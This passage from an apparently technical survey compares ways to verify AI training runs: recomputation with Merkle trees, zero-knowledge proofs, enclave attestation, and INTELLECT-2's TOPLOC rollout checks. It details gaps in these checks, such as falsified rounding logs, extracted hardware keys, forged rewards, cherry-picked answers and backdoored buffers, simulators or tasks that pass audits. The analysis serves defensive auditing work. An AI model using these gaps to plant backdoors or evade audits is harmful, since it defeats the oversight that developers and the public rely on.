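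The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each higher hash covers those below it, up to a single root. If the roots match, all the checkpoints match. Otherwise, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then recompute only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to decide who is wrong.

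Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed rounding logs for ResNet-50 took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over the full run of 78,200 steps. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step, so it may be possible to shrink the logs.

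A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU could falsify some of the logged directions. If n values are close enough to a boundary, this lets the trainer choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work. They also haven't adapted the method to training spread across many machines, which large language models require.

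### Zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat the run, an auditor must see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and weights, which, like hashes, fix their contents without revealing them. The trainer then expresses every training step as a set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy them. Faking the proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

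The difficulty is the time needed to generate the proof. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduced Kaizen, a system that proves the training of deep networks and combines the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof stays small. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report about 15 minutes in *zkLLMPoT*. At those speeds, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take between 33 and 48 days.

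Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by checking the finished model instead of the training run. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. The time this takes doesn't depend on how long training lasted. It took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations they benchmarked. The system proves only how well the finished model scores on those texts, although the paper's full title uses the term "proof of training". A backdoored model would therefore pass unless the texts happened to contain the trigger.

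*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which connects the two kinds of proof. The trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request any calculation on the weights and data, along with a proof of the result. In principle, an auditor could use this to search private training data for known poisoned examples without seeing the rest.

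### Attestation by secure hardware

A processor can also provide signed evidence of which program it is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. When the program loads, the hardware calculates its hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on NVIDIA's recent chips, the main processor and the GPU each supply a signed report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of reports passes verification.

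Attestation in a trusted execution environment is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the attestation itself on a machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, running a language model in such an environment slows it by less than 7% at 8 billion weights and by almost nothing at 70 billion. Training on many GPUs may slow down more because it involves much more traffic between chips.

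Many older GPUs have no enclave. For these, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the weights, optimiser and random numbers in an enclave on the main processor, while the GPU computes the gradients. The enclave recomputes only a random sample of the GPU's work, so a few false gradients could go undetected, as in the sampling example.

Attestation depends on the hardware's key staying secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. A dishonest trainer is well placed to try because the machine is in their own building. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes memory encryption as a safeguard against someone who taps the wires between processor and memory, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that current secure hardware lacks resistance to physical attack.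 Attestation is therefore more reliable when the attacker is a remote intruder than when the attacker owns the machine.

The signed hash also covers only what the machine loaded at launch. If the program later downloads a package or a dataset, the approved code itself has to check that file's hash.

| Method | Largest model tested | Verifier sees data and weights | Catches a single altered step |
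|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recomputation with memory tests | 1 billion weights for the memory tests | yes | seldom, unless it stands out |
| Full recomputation | 117 million weights | yes | yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | no | yes |
| Secure hardware | 70 billion weights, running rather than training | no | yes, if the hardware is sound |

### What reinforcement learning adds

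All these methods are simplest when the training data exists before the run. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can calculate a seed from data the agent hasn't produced yet.

A trainer could save all the rollouts and declare them as the training data. Recomputing the updates would then show that they followed from those rollouts, but not that the rollouts were genuine. To check that, the verifier would have to replay the rollouts. In the corridor, this requires only the robot's policy and the random numbers used to choose its actions. With a physics simulator, it also requires the same simulator version and simulator seed, and small rounding differences can still change the robot's path.

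A training run is harder to replay if the agent used outside tools. If the agent read a web page during training, the page may have changed since. The trainer can save a copy but could also forge one, so the verifier would need a copy that comes from a party it trusts or is signed by the website. The same applies to the outputs of a grader that runs on another company's servers.

Large systems also divide the work among machines that don't wait for each other. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which some machines generate rollouts, others update the weights, and a separate cluster grades the answers. Finished rollouts enter a shared buffer, and the trainer takes batches from it. The contents of a batch can depend on which machine finishes first, so a checkable record has to include the order in which rollouts arrived and the version of the weights that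 generated each one.

Even with the same weights, the machines that generate text and those that train on it calculate slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes this to the machines running different software and adding numbers in different orders. It introduces VeXact, a text generator that removes the mismatch but runs more slowly. VeXact is meant for studying unstable training, but a verifier could use the same technique to replay rollouts more exactly.

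### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from untrusted machines

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) put rollout checks into practice in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, used GRPO to train a 32-billion-weight language model on maths and programming tasks. Volunteers' machines generated the answers, a trusted cluster updated the weights, and trusted validators checked the volunteers' work. Generating the answers took more than four times as much computation as updating the weights. Blagoev and colleagues had no such trusted parties in their experiments on poisoned answers.

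The main check is TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Before a language model picks a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a model with 8 billion weights. Every 32 tokens, the volunteer's machine takes the 128 largest numbers, which rounding affects least, and finds a polynomial that passes through their positions and values. Its coefficients take up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the numbers for those 32 tokens.

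The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the largest numbers with the record. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. Secretly changing the prompt altered at least 67, and using another model altered at least 125. By comparison, Ong and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof for one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days.

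In INTELLECT-2, producing the TOPLOC records slowed generation by about 1%. Validators checked random subsets of the answers, usually within a minute, and the system penalised and expelled any machine whose file failed the check. The table lists TOPLOC and the other main checks, along with gaps that follow from how each works.

| Check | What it is meant to catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
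| TOPLOC record | another model, prompt or numerical precision | a slightly retrained copy of the model |
| Answer ends at the length limit, or with an end token whose probability exceeds 10% | answers cut short to save computing time | an early ending that the model finds plausible |
| Pattern of token probabilities | text from a smaller model | a few deliberately chosen tokens |
| Task choice fixed by a seed | machines picking easy tasks | discarding unwanted answers to an assigned task |
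| Limits on reported rewards and advantages | impossible values | false values within the limits |

TOPLOC can't stop a volunteer from generating many answers and sending only the one they prefer, as in Blagoev and colleagues' long-answer attack. INTELLECT-2's seed fixes the choice of task, but its published checks do not fix the random numbers used to select each token. Fixing those too would leave a volunteer much less choice over which answer to send.

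The rewards are a more serious gap. The volunteers' machines ran the tests on generated code, and Jaghouar and colleagues list no check in which a validator recalculates a reward. A volunteer could therefore give a wrong answer a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0, and the update would make the wrong answer more likely. For maths problems, a validator could prevent this with little compute by comparing each answer with the known result, but for programming tasks it would have to run untrusted code in isolation.

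These checks protect the trainer from the volunteers, but they don't prove to an outsider what the trainer did. An outsider would also need evidence, for example from recomputation or attestation, that the trusted cluster used the approved rollouts and computed the updates correctly.

### A genuine run of a malicious program

Even a perfect proof shows only that the declared program ran on the declared inputs. Suppose a developer unknowingly declares a training program that contains TrojanentRL's rollout buffer. Repeating the run with the same buffer would reproduce the backdoor, a zero-knowledge proof of the run would be valid, and an enclave would sign the correct hash. The same is true if the declared simulator contains Daze, or if the declared tasks include the 200 poisoned ones from *Backdoors in RLVR*.

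The auditor can learn more by replacing one component with an independently written version. A rollout buffer only stores and returns records, so its replacement should return exactly the same ones. If the auditor replays the saved rollouts through a clean buffer, the first batch that TrojanentRL altered will produce different weights, and a binary search will find that batch. A simulator is harder to replace because two untampered physics programs rarely produce exactly the same results, and a neural-network grader has no independent copy to compare it with.
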